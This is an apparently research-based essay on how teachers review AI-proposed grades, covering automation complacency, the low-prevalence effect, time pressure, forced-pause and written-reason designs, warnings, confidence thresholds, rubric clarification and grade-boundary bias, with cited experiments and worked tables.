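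The researchers had hoped that disagreement among the five runs would help graders spot doubtful marks. They tried the spread of the scores, their variance and how far a score lay from the average, but found no cut-off that reliably separated harmless variation from real errors. One likely reason is that a model can make the same mistake every time. An early grading key awarded four points for factorising an expression, and the model gave credit for any factorisation, even one that didn't help solve the problem. Five runs that all made this mistake would agree with one another. A school that wanted to send only doubtful scripts to teachers would need a better way of identifying them.

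### Why people miss errors in a system that is usually right

If wide disagreements occur in 3 percent of cases, a grader reviewing 30 answers will see about one. She has to stay alert through the other 29, probably with other work waiting.

People who monitor a system that usually works tend to check it less than they should, which researchers call *complacency*. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of studies of automated and decision support systems, found that complacency occurs when other tasks compete with monitoring for people's attention. The review was not about grading, but teachers often work under these conditions. A teacher may review marks between lessons, and even on the grading screen she may be busy rewriting a comment because the student will read it, while leaving the score alone takes no effort.

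People miss rare errors even when they have nothing else to do. In visual search tasks, such as looking for weapons in X-rays of bags, people miss a larger share of the targets when few images contain one. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that in the first experiment, by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7 percent of targets when 50 percent of images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that untrained people sometimes miss 40 percent or more when a target appears in one image in ten. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, cite studies that found the effect even in trained radiologists and airport screeners.

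One explanation is that people who rarely find anything stop looking sooner. Becker and colleagues had 102 students search for a letter T among Ls, with a T in only 10 percent of the displays. When they added 50 displays that often contained a T and showed students the right answer after each one, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays and took slightly longer to decide that a display had none, about 3.0 seconds instead of 2.8. Later experiments in the paper suggest that the extra displays worked because students came to expect more targets, and that they helped mainly with targets of the same kind.

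If this also holds for marking, planting errors to measure how a teacher reviews would also change how she reviews. A teacher who keeps finding inflated scores may look harder for them, so she would catch a larger share of them during the test than she usually does, but she might be no better at noticing an invented deduction.

Attention can also drift. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10 or 50 percent of displays. They attribute most misses of the rare targets to mind wandering.

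Deciding whether an essay deserves 14 or 11 is very different from spotting a T or a weapon. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) comes somewhat closer, because it studied people judging images to produce labels for AI. They too missed a larger share of targets as targets became rarer. In one study, when 10 percent of images were targets, individuals missed more than half of them. Combining several people's answers made this worse, because most people made the same mistake. A second reviewer may therefore add little protection against a rare error if she expects correct marks as strongly as the first does.

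How often reviewers encounter errors also depends on what they check. In the Michigan trial, the AI made about 35 judgements per essay and perhaps 15 percent were wrong, so an assistant would encounter roughly five errors in each essay. A teacher who reviews only a total score for each essay, from a tool that is nearly always within a point, might go through a whole class set without finding anything to change.

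### What happens as AI marking improves

A more accurate AI can leave students better off overall even if teachers miss a larger share of its mistakes. Suppose an AI proposes 1,000 marks and teachers miss wrong ones at the rates in Wolfe's experiment. They would miss 35 errors if 500 marks were wrong (7 percent) and 3 if only 10 were wrong (30 percent). Far fewer students would receive a wrong grade in the second case, but each student whose proposed mark was wrong would be about four times as likely to keep it. The number of missed errors would rise only if the share missed grew faster than the number of errors fell.

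Better AI can also give a teacher who never gets bored or distracted a reason to check less. Lijo models a worker who weighs the time spent checking against the cost of the errors that get through. Below a certain error rate, checking costs more than it saves:

threshold = average time to find an error ÷ (cost of a missed error − cost of fixing it now)

Above the threshold, the best checking time is:

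checking time = average time to find an error × ln(AI's error rate ÷ threshold)

Here *ln* is the natural logarithm. In an invented grading example, finding an error takes three minutes of checking on average, fixing it takes five minutes, and a wrong mark that gets through costs 65 minutes later, when the student complains and someone has to re-mark the essay. The threshold is 3 ÷ 60, or 5 percent. For 1,000 essays, the model gives these results:

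| Wrong AI marks | Best checking time per essay | Wrong marks corrected | Wrong marks left | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4.2 minutes | 150 | 50 | 85% |
| 100 | 2.1 minutes | 50 | 50 | 95% |
| 50 | None | 0 | 50 | 100% |
| 20 | None | 0 | 20 | 100% |

As the AI's errors fall from 200 to 50, the teacher saves time, but her students get just as many wrong grades because she checks less as the AI improves. The share of errors she catches falls from 75 percent to zero. A rising approval rate, like the one Agilix reported for BusyBee, could therefore come from a better AI without students' final grades becoming more accurate. Students start to benefit only when the AI's error rate falls below 5 percent.

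The model assumes that the teacher knows how often the AI is wrong. If it is wrong on 200 essays but she believes the number is 100, she will check each essay for 2.1 minutes and leave 100 wrong marks instead of 50. The model also assumes that she considers all the consequences of a missed error, although many may fall on the student or a colleague. A mark that is too high may never cause her any trouble. If she considers only her own time, she will spend less time checking than the table suggests.

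Lijo tested part of the model on an AI reviewer, which checked draft business briefs with nine figures each. When he told the reviewer that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer figures per brief than when it had the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5 percent of briefs, up from none. The test involved no human reviewers, so it does not show that teachers would respond the same way.

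### What time pressure adds

The experiment in *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) varied the time that 28 pathology experts had to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone and, at least two weeks later, saw the same images with an AI's estimate. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images. The AI was a real system that was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the others.

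AI reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But it also misled some of them. The researchers counted an estimate as right if it was on the correct side of 25 percent, a threshold that matters for DNA testing. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI, or about 7 percent, an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after seeing a wrong suggestion. In 29 others, an expert who had been wrong alone gave a right answer after seeing a correct suggestion.

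The 7 percent is a share of all the estimates, including those for which the AI was right, so the risk was higher when the AI was wrong. But nobody repeated the task without AI, and some experts might have changed their answers on a second look anyway.

This happened 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it. The errors were larger under time pressure, averaging 27.8 points instead of 19.4, but with so few cases the margin of error on the difference is roughly 12 points. There is better evidence that the experts relied more on the AI when they were rushed. They moved 54 percent of the way towards its estimate with the countdown and 48 percent without it, a statistically significant difference.

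Relying more on advice can be sensible when time pressure makes a person's own estimates worse. Assuming the AI was typically off by 14 points, the formula for how far to move towards its suggestion gives 48 percent of the way without the countdown and 54 percent with it, exactly as far as the experts moved. The danger is that they also moved towards the AI when its suggestions were poor, though the researchers found that they moved less.

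Other experiments on time pressure have had conflicting results. Rosbach and colleagues cite one by Rastogi and colleagues (2022), in which people predicted students' performance with help from AI and stayed closer to the AI's predictions when time was short. They also cite research in which people relied less on automation when they had to act quickly. They point out that pathologists usually feel rushed because they have many cases, not because each case has a time limit. The same is true of a teacher with 150 essays, who can spend ten minutes on the first but will then have less time for the rest.

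The evidence from schools is indirect. *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching* (Sungu, Lira and Duckworth, draft released June 2026) reports a randomised trial of an AI assistant with 193 teachers and more than 2,800 students in a chain of Turkish schools. The trial did not study grading. *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* (Barshay, 2026) reports that teachers used the assistant mainly to produce lecture notes, assignments and exams. Their students found lessons less interesting and enjoyable than the comparison group did. Exam results did not change on average, but they fell among students whose teachers had been less effective before the trial.

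Sungu suspects that weaker teachers used the AI's materials without revising them. Kirschner reports in *Efficient ≠ Good* that the median conversation with the assistant contained only two teacher prompts, which the researchers took as a sign that teachers accepted its output with little further work. But teachers could have edited the materials outside the assistant, and the researchers did not examine the materials or observe lessons. Even if these teachers used AI drafts unchanged, they might check a student's grade more carefully than a worksheet.

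No published experiment appears to have varied how many AI-proposed grades teachers must review. A direct test would randomly assign teachers to review either 30 or 150 essays, with the same deadline and the same proportion of planted errors. Varying that proportion as well would show whether teachers miss a larger share of errors when errors are rarer, and whether a heavier workload makes this worse.

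## Which ways of arranging review help teachers catch errors?

Schools can change when a teacher sees a proposed grade and what she must do before approving it, even though they can't easily give her more time to review. Researchers have tested several of these changes on students, trained tutors and people recruited online. No published experiment appears to have tested any of them on teachers reviewing AI-proposed grades.

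### Marking before the AI's score appears

If a teacher decides on a mark before seeing the AI's, the AI's mark can't influence her first judgement. When the two marks differ widely, she has a reason to reread the essay, and she will sometimes find that she missed something herself.

The drawback is that the teacher has to do the marking herself. The teacher with 150 essays needed 25 hours to mark them alone, and 13 hours to read them and check the AI's marks and comments. If deciding on a mark takes her two minutes per essay, marking first adds 5 hours to the 13. She still saves 7 hours, mostly because the AI drafts the comments, but without marking first she would save 12.

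A school could limit the extra time by hiding the AI's score on a random tenth of the essays. The software should choose them, because a teacher in a hurry might pick the short ones. With 150 essays, the teacher would mark 15 before seeing the AI's scores, which would add only half an hour. The other 135 students would get no direct protection from anchoring, but the 15 essays could reveal a mistake that the AI keeps making, and the teacher could then look for it in the rest. If the mistake affects one essay in ten, the chance that at least one of the 15 contains it is 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or 79 percent. If it affects one in 50, the chance is only 26 percent.

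The best-known experiment on committing to an answer before seeing the AI's used questions about nutrition rather than marking. In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), 199 people recruited online looked at pictures of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the questions. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three *cognitive forcing* designs, meant to make people think before accepting a suggestion. They had to answer before the suggestion appeared, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

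When the AI was wrong, people identified the right ingredient 8 percent of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately and 27 percent of the time if they used the forcing designs. People without AI were right 49 percent of the time on the same questions, so the forcing designs recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong suggestions.

The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than a 30-second wait. People who answered first should have done about as well as those without AI if they had kept their original answers. But the published averages combine the three designs and don't show how many people switched from a right answer to a wrong one. A school that asks teachers to mark first should record that mark, so that someone can check the cases where a teacher changed it to match the AI's.

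Across all the questions, people were almost equally accurate with forcing (57 percent) and without it (56 percent). Since forcing helped when the AI was wrong, it must have lowered accuracy when the AI was right. A rough calculation from the averages puts accuracy on those questions at 67 percent with forcing and 72 percent without. In grading, the equivalent would be teachers overriding more correct AI grades.

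Later research has not always confirmed the benefit. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbot designs that reviews this research, describes an experiment in which 373 participants judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced, particularly among people who dislike effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues had also found that forcing was most helpful to people who enjoy such thinking.

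Participants in the meal experiment tended to like a design less if they did better with it when the AI was wrong. An interviewee in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* expects people to abandon such systems in routine work, though perhaps not in medicine or law. A teacher who can't switch the feature off could bypass it by typing 12 for every essay and then accepting the AI's marks.

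### Having to give a reason

Writing a reason for a grade without looking at the work is harder than typing a number. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) tested the effect of requiring written reasons with 129 students in a university data science course. Each student wrote a short research proposal and received eight suggestions for improving it from OpenAI's GPT-4.1, four of them deliberately flawed. One of the flawed suggestions recommended an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references. Half the students accepted or rejected each suggestion with a click, while the other half also had to write a reason for each decision.

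Students who gave reasons accepted 41 percent of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65 percent for students who didn't. They accepted 86 percent of the sound suggestions, compared with 81 percent, but that difference could easily be chance. Unlike forcing in the meal experiment, giving reasons helped students reject bad advice without making them reject more good advice.

Requiring a separate click for each suggestion seemed to make no difference by itself. Of the students who had to click on each of the eight suggestions, 31 percent accepted them all, compared with 32 percent of those who could accept all eight at once. Grading products that only require the teacher to approve each rubric item may therefore do little to help her catch errors.

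Many of the written reasons were shallow. Some students accepted flawed suggestions with comments such as "worth adding", and some rejected every flawed one as "Not really necessary". Only 14 of the students who rejected the suggestion with the fictitious references mentioned a factual problem. Another 18 rejected it solely because it contradicted their argument or seemed irrelevant. These 18 made the right decision, but the same reasoning could lead them to reject a sound suggestion that offered a useful counterargument.

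Among students who did not accept everything, the median time spent on the eight decisions was 297 seconds when they had to give reasons and 121 seconds when they did not, a difference of 22 seconds per decision. At that rate, giving one reason per essay would add 55 minutes to the review of 150 essays, and giving one for each of four rubric criteria would add 3 hours 40 minutes.

The benefit might be smaller in grading. Half of the suggestions were flawed, so students had many errors to find, but a teacher who has just approved 40 correct marks might paste in the same reason for the next one. The researchers also note that asking for reasons may have hinted that some suggestions were suspect. However, students might have written better reasons if the activity had counted towards their grades.

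It also matters which decisions require the extra work. Tao and colleagues asked students for a reason whether they accepted or rejected a suggestion. Benchmark Education's grading tool prompts teachers for a reason only when they override a score, and they can skip it. *Bias in the Loop* tested a stricter requirement that also applied only to rejections. Its participants checked figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions. Half had to enter the right figure whenever they marked the AI's figure wrong, while the others only had to mark it wrong.

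Participants who had to enter the right figure missed more of the AI's errors. They also made fewer false overrides, perhaps because searching for a better figure showed them that the AI's was right. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 percent compared with 66, but the difference disappeared after the researchers accounted for participants' characteristics. Four of the seven AI figures counted in this result were wrong. If nine in ten of the AI's marks were right, as they might be in a school, avoiding false overrides would have a larger effect on overall accuracy. Accuracy could then rise even if teachers corrected fewer of the AI's wrong marks.

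### Warnings and training

A warning about AI error takes almost no time, and most grading products already carry one. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested warnings in three experiments with 175, 198 and 243 participants. Participants imagined they were clinicians and classified invented tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more common. They classified 60 samples with help from a simulated AI that kept making the same kind of mistake, then 25 alone.

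In the first experiment, some participants learned that the AI was wrong 20 percent of the time and others that it was right 80 percent of the time. The first group followed fewer of its wrong suggestions. A more general warning about errors and bias also helped in the second experiment. In the third, people who had been warned still made more errors with the AI than people who classified the samples without the AI.

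The final 25 samples tested whether people carried the AI's bias into their own work. People had done so in an earlier study by the same researchers, and the warnings reduced this effect. If the same happens in marking, a teacher who spends a term approving harsh marks may become harsher herself. Hiding the AI's score on a random tenth of essays would then offer less protection, because her own marks would already have moved towards the AI's.

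Other researchers have found that warnings do not help people catch AI errors and can hinder them. *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?*, published by the German research centre TRR 318, describes experiments in which people classified images with an AI whose advice deteriorated. Urging them to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to make it worse. In the experiment by Tao and colleagues, every student saw a note that AI-generated content can include mistakes, but those who did not have to give reasons still accepted 65 percent of the flawed suggestions.

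The results may conflict because general scepticism doesn't help people decide which suggestions to doubt. A teacher who becomes equally suspicious of every mark may change correct marks as well as wrong ones. A school could instead tell her where the tool has failed, for example that it misses faint handwriting, so that she knows which scripts to check against the original page. Nobody appears to have tested this kind of warning on teachers.

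Short courses on how AI works have the same weakness. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned some final-year high-school students to read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it properly. Students then solved mathematics puzzles with recommendations from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong, and followed the wrong ones 52.1 percent of the time. Reading the text did not significantly reduce how often they did so. A University of Warwick summary of the paper adds that students who read the text ignored more of the correct advice.

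Longer, more practical training may work better. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a two-hour workshop improved how middle-school students used a language model in a science task, at least in the short term. The researchers recommend teaching students both how AI works and how to question its answers. For teachers, the equivalent might be an afternoon spent finding grading errors in AI-marked essays from their own subject.

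It is not clear that anyone is testing such training. In the trial registered as *Teacher Biases and AI*, "trained" refers to the AI assistant, so the results will not show whether training teachers helps.

### Choosing and paying reviewers

*Bias in the Loop* found that sceptics caught more errors and were more accurate overall, but also made more false overrides. A separate survey measured the attitudes of 1,230 of the participants a week before the task, so checking the AI's figures could not have shaped their answers. The researchers did not assign attitudes at random, so sceptical people may differ in other ways that make them better at checking.

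Selecting reviewers by questionnaire may be difficult. *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025) studied students who used an AI chatbot for programming questions. Those who knew more about programming or enjoyed effortful thinking were better at judging when to follow its advice. However, nothing the researchers measured beforehand predicted how often students followed wrong advice.

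Experience in education did not guarantee accuracy in an experiment reported in *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025). In it, 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. When the AI was wrong and participants had only its verdict to help them, the trained tutors misjudged 66 percent of cases and the online recruits 76 percent. But across the whole experiment, the trained tutors were less accurate, at 71 percent compared with 75, because they rejected more of the AI's correct verdicts. They were also much younger than the online recruits, so their training may not explain the difference.

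A class's own teacher usually has to review its essays, but the school has more choice about who rechecks a sample of them. A colleague who doubts AI grading may be a good candidate, provided that the school also counts how many correct marks she changes.

Extra pay is unlikely to help teachers catch errors. In *Bias in the Loop*, half of the participants could earn a £0.75 bonus, on top of £1.95 for the task, if they finished among the most accurate tenth. The offer had no consistent effect on accuracy or corrections. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports a small benefit in another experiment, where people answered questions with an AI that was usually wrong. Payment raised their accuracy from 9 to 16 percent, but people without AI reached 27 percent. Paying teachers for each correction could make grades worse, because they would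 earn as much for changing a correct grade as for fixing a wrong one.

### Showing the AI's reasons

Many grading tools explain their marks, and some highlight the passages they relied on. Chen and colleagues compared the two by showing participants the AI's verdict alone, with written reasons, with highlighted passages, or with both. The AI was wrong in four of every 20 cases. The table gives the results for the trained tutors.

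| What tutors saw | Wrong answers when the AI was wrong | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 52% | 6.7 seconds |
| AI's verdict | 66% | 5.9 seconds |
| Verdict and written reasons | 75% | 10.3 seconds |
| Verdict and highlighted passages | 65% | 11.1 seconds |
| Verdict, reasons and passages | 72% | 11.9 seconds |

Taken together, tutors and the other participants followed a significantly larger share of the AI's errors when they saw written reasons, while highlighting made no clear difference. Neither improved overall accuracy, and both took extra time. The tutors were judging short pieces of praise that they could read in seconds, so reasons might be more useful for a long essay.

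*AI Watchdog* cites five experiments, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task. In grading, the effort of checking depends on the explanation. If the AI deducts a mark because "the second paragraph gives no source", the teacher can check that paragraph for a source. If it deducts a mark because "the analysis lacks depth", she has to judge the whole analysis herself, and she may not do so if the explanation is fluent.

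Links to the original material seem to help reviewers catch errors more than explanations do. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes earlier research in which explanations made people trust both right and wrong AI answers more, while clickable sources made them less likely to accept wrong ones. A grading tool could link each deduction to a line of the essay. This would expose a misread sentence, but not a page the AI never saw, because every link would lead to a page it had read. To catch a missed page, the teacher needs to see which parts of the work the AI did not use.

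Another possibility is to show only part of the explanation, so that the reviewer has to work out the rest. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions among 264 people looking for the shortest path through a network and 210 people correcting spelling and grammar. But *AI Watchdog* cites evidence that partial solutions help less than complete ones, so a school has little reason to hide part of an explanation that teachers can easily check.

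### Sending only doubtful marks to the teacher

A teacher might catch more errors if she reviewed fewer marks. Some grading systems attach a confidence level to each mark, based on the probability the model assigns to it or how often repeated runs agree. The school sets a threshold, and the teacher reviews only the marks below it. Raising the threshold sends her more marks, including more of the wrong ones.

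She cannot correct an error that never reaches her, so the overall detection rate is:

share of AI errors sent to the teacher × her detection rate on the marks she reviews

Suppose an AI proposes 1,000 marks and gets 100 wrong. The teacher catches half of the errors if she has to review them all, but 80 percent if she has only 200 to check and can take her time.

| Arrangement | Marks reviewed | Errors among them | Errors corrected | Errors left |
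|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher reviews everything | 1,000 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Threshold catches most errors | 200 | 60 | 48 | 52 |
| Threshold catches few errors | 200 | 30 | 24 | 76 |

If 60 of the 100 errors fall below the threshold, the teacher catches almost as many as she would by reviewing everything, with a fifth of the work. To catch more, she would need at least 63 to fall below it. She might catch more than 80 percent of the errors she reviews if finding them more often keeps her alert. But students whose wrong marks fall above the threshold can get them corrected only if they complain.

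Confident errors are therefore the main danger. A model that misapplies a criterion may do so the same way every time, and in Brussels disagreement between repeated runs did not reliably reveal GPT-5.1's errors. The software that Xiao and colleagues tested, however, agreed less with the reference scores when its confidence was low. A confidence level can therefore be useful but still not reliable enough for choosing which students get a review.

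*LLM-based Automated Grading with Human-in-the-Loop* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure called *misconfidence* to identify the answers that are hardest for a model to grade. It compares the probability the model gave the right grade with the probability it gave the most likely wrong one. If the model gave a wrong grade a probability of 95 percent and the right one 4 percent, for example, it made a confident error. Misconfidence can only be calculated when the right grade is known. It can therefore help developers improve a system using answers that experts have already marked, but teachers can't use it to decide which new grades to distrust.

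A school can test its threshold by blind-marking some scripts from above it. If the AI graded many of those scripts wrongly, the school can raise the threshold or return to reviewing every grade.

Showing the AI's confidence level to a teacher who still reviews every mark is a weaker measure. In the meal experiment, one of the two designs without forcing showed the AI's confidence whenever the AI was unsure, and people did not do significantly better with it than with an explanation alone.

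Software can also check whether marks are consistent. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026) notes that simple AI graders mark each answer without remembering earlier decisions, and that a useful assistant should flag inconsistent cases for a person. If two students give the same explanation and receive 3 and 4 points, at least one mark is probably wrong, however confident the model was. But this check misses the error if the AI wrongly gives both students 3.

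### Fixing the rubric before marking starts

Reviewers find some errors much harder to catch than others. In *Bias in the Loop*, they caught 82 percent of typing errors and about 77 percent of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31 percent of errors they could spot only by understanding the rules for which emissions count. The equivalent error in grading is an AI misapplying a criterion, and teachers can prevent some of these errors by clarifying the criterion before the AI uses it.

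Suppose a rubric awards a point for "relevant evidence" without saying whether a personal anecdote counts. The AI may count anecdotes and give the point to 40 students, and a teacher who disagrees would have to notice and correct 40 marks. If the software prompts her to clarify the rule before grading, she only has to decide once. A careless decision would also affect all 40 students, so she should first try the revised rubric on a few essays she has already marked.

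GradeHITL, built by Li and colleagues, generates such questions about the rubric. It uses GPT-4o to grade answers that experts have already marked, and prioritizes questions arising from the grades on which the model was least confident. A human expert answers the top questions. The system keeps the answers that lead to correct grades, uses them to add rules to the rubric, and tests the new version.

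The researchers tried it on 1,376 answers to six questions about teaching mathematics, each graded on a three-point scale. GradeHITL matched the experts' grades more often than a fully automated version on every question, by 2 to 4 percentage points:

| Method | Average accuracy over six questions |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o with an ordinary prompt | 62% |
| Automated rubric improvement | 80% |
| GradeHITL, choosing answered questions at random | 80% |
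| GradeHITL, choosing the most useful ones | 82% |

Most of the improvement came from automated changes to the rubric, which relied on the experts' grades but not on any conversation with them. The answered questions helped only when the system had learned which ones to use. Each graded question had only about 46 test answers, so a gain of 2 percentage points is about one more correct grade. A language model also answered the questions that the expert didn't get to, so even this small gain may not come entirely from the expert.

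GradeHITL needed about 180 expert-graded answers to each question before it could improve the rubric. An exam board could justify that much grading for a question that thousands of students will answer, but a teacher with 150 essays doesn't have enough of them. She could still do a simpler version by marking ten essays, comparing her marks with the AI's, and rewriting any criterion where the two sets of marks differ.

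Lu and colleagues think the detailed rubrics in the Michigan trial also made the AI's suggestions easier for assistants to use. But the trial did not vary the rubric separately, and neither study tested whether clearer criteria help reviewers catch the errors that remain.

### The remedies compared

The table ranks the remedies by how strong the evidence is that they help reviewers catch errors or leave fewer errors to catch. For the remedies in the last four rows, the main test showed either no benefit or harm.

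| Remedy | Main evidence | Who took part | Result | Cost in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reason for every decision | Tao and colleagues, randomised experiment | 129 university students | Accepted 41% of flawed suggestions instead of 65% | Decisions took more than twice as long |
| Answering before seeing the AI's suggestion, or another forced pause | Buçinca and colleagues, randomised experiment | 199 people online | Right 27% of the time instead of 8% when the AI was wrong; forcing failed in a later psychiatric experiment | High for every script, low for a random tenth |
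| Warning about errors | Vicente and Matute, three experiments | 616 people in total | Followed fewer wrong suggestions; TRR 318 describes the opposite result | Almost none |
| Clearer rubric | Li and colleagues, comparison of grading systems | One expert answering questions; no reviewers | AI accuracy rose by 2 to 4 points | High at the start, then none per script |
| Sceptical reviewers | *Bias in the Loop*, correlation | 1,230 people online | Missed fewer errors but made more false overrides | None |
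| Reviewing only doubtful marks | No test of reviewers found | None | Depends on how many errors the AI makes confidently | Saves time |
| Highlighted passages | Chen and colleagues, randomised experiment | 47 tutors and 48 people online | No clear effect on errors | Nearly doubled the time per case |
| Bonus for accuracy | *Bias in the Loop*, randomised experiment | 2,784 people online | No consistent effect; The Next Web reports a small gain elsewhere | None |
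| Short text about AI | Puppart and Aru, randomised experiment | Final-year high-school students | No significant reduction in wrong advice followed | Low |
| AI's written reasons | Chen and colleagues, randomised experiment | 47 tutors and 48 people online | Followed more of the AI's errors | Over 70% more time per case |

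## Is review worth having if it rarely changes a grade?

If the AI is usually right, a teacher will approve most of its grades, however well the school arranges review. Whether reviewing them is a good use of her time depends partly on facts the school can check, such as whether her few changes improve the grades, and partly on what she owes her students.

### Accepting an AI that marks as well as a teacher

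Two experienced teachers often give the same essay different marks. If an AI's marks differ from a teacher's by no more than a colleague's would, changing them mostly replaces one reasonable opinion with another, and sometimes replaces a right mark with a wrong one. A teacher who accepts nearly all of them would then be relying on a competent marker, and she could use the extra time to work on her lessons.

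*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) gives this argument some support. Green reviewed 41 policy documents and compared them with research on how people use algorithms. Some warn that decisions should count as automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. Green objects that more disagreement doesn't help if people disagree in the wrong cases. US judges, for example, have often overridden recommendations to release defendants, and treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. But he also cites an evaluation in which child welfare staff overrode many of a screening tool's errors.

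Teachers also appear to have made poor overrides in a medical education study. In *Improving Medical Assessment Validity with Generative AI*, Lopes, Kubrusly and colleagues (2026) built a version of ChatGPT that classifies exam questions by the kind of thinking they require, such as remembering a fact or analysing a case. It did not mark students' answers. Its classifications matched the expert standard on 95 of 100 test questions. Four professors then used it and followed its suggestions 75.2 percent of the time. When they overruled it, they were right only 29.4 percent of the time. The paper reports that professors classified questions more accurately with the AI's help, but gives no before-and-after figures.

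The 29.4 percent is weak evidence against overrides. It comes from one of the two professors whose decisions Lopes and colleagues report in detail, who was right in 5 cases out of 17. The other was right in one case out of three. Both counts include only questions on which the professor's first answer differed from the expert's, so they leave out cases where a professor was right from the start and rejected a wrong suggestion.

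Real exams are a better test. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, Rayed AlGhamdi compared his own marks on 20 handwritten computer graphics papers with those of Claude Code, a coding tool made by Anthropic. The correlation was 0.97, higher than most in the earlier studies he cites, but he calculated it after revising some of the marks. Before that, the two sets differed by at least half a mark on 116 of 440 items. He rechecked these, raised eight of his own marks to match the AI's, changed three more of his own on one student's drawings, and overruled the AI on seven. He left nearly all the other differences because he found no clear error in either mark.

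This supports the case for acceptance, because AlGhamdi corrected more of his own marks than the AI's and most of the disagreements had no obvious right answer. However, he knew both marks when he made these decisions, and his revisions brought the two sets closer together. On a second sample of 15 papers, where he revised nothing, the AI's marks were 1.18 higher than his on average, compared with 0.68 on the first. The case for acceptance also depends on whether a second teacher would have agreed with him more closely than the AI did, which nobody knows because he was the only human marker.

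AI did much worse on a mathematics exam. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* compared marks from six AI models with human marks for 28 students' answers to seven discrete mathematics questions. The best correlation between AI and human total scores was 0.58. Even the most accurate model was off by 8 marks on average, in a class whose totals spanned only about 30. At best, a model's mark for a question was identical to the human mark 22 percent of the time.

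The instructions also made a large difference. Asking for more generous partial credit reduced every model's average error. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the average error in total scores fell from 12.7 marks to 8, but the correlation also fell, from 0.58 to 0.34. Its marks were closer to the human ones, but it was worse at distinguishing strong students from weak ones. A good result with one set of instructions may not hold with another. This study also did not check how closely two human markers would have agreed.

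A school could test the case for accepting the AI's grades by having two teachers mark the same work blind. If the teachers agreed with each other much more closely than either agreed with the AI, the AI would not be marking as well as a teacher. The case would also fail if reviewers' changes consistently moved grades closer to the blind marks, because students would lose out whenever a teacher approved a grade without checking it.

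### Small biases at grade boundaries

An extra 0.68 marks out of 20 can change a student's grade. AlGhamdi's exam had grade boundaries at 10 for a pass, 14 for a B and 17 for an A, so a student he would have failed with 9.5 would pass with the extra 0.68.

If the AI added exactly 0.68 to every mark, about one student in six would receive a better grade than the teacher would have given. About 8 percent of students would move up past the pass mark, 7 percent into a B and 2 percent into an A. This rough estimate assumes that marks follow a bell curve with the same average (11.45) and standard deviation (2.79) as AlGhamdi's. If the AI added 1.18, as in the second sample, nearly three in ten students would receive a better grade.

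The amount the AI added varied from paper to paper. For about 95 percent of papers, its total would fall between 0.66 marks below AlGhamdi's and 2.01 marks above. He reverses these limits in his discussion section, which makes the AI look harsh when it was generous. A paper that the AI gives 11 could therefore deserve a 9, so a teacher who wants to catch undeserved passes should look hardest at papers just above the pass mark.

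AlGhamdi had the software flag any paper within two marks of a grade boundary. On this exam, this rule covers every total from 8 to 19, and it accounted for most of the 46 papers flagged out of 60. Reviewing only borderline papers therefore saves little work on a short exam with several boundaries. It would save more on an exam marked out of 100 with a single pass mark.

A steady bias, like the gaps between groups of students, is hard to notice in a single paper. A school that measured the bias on enough blind-marked papers could subtract it from every score, but the AI's scores would still be too high on some papers and too low on others. Subtracting 0.68 from the AI's totals in AlGhamdi's first sample would leave most of them within about 1.3 marks of his.

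### When approval shifts the blame

A teacher's approval may do harm if it leads a school to trust a tool it should have tested and makes the teacher responsible for the tool's mistakes. Improving a few grades might not make up for that harm.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) explains how blame for an automated system's failure shifts to a person who had little control over the system. Elish calls this person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her examples is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Soon afterwards, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the safety driver. The driver had been looking down, but she had not designed the car. Investigators later reported that Uber's software had failed to recognise the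 pedestrian, and that the car's own automatic braking did not work while that software was driving.

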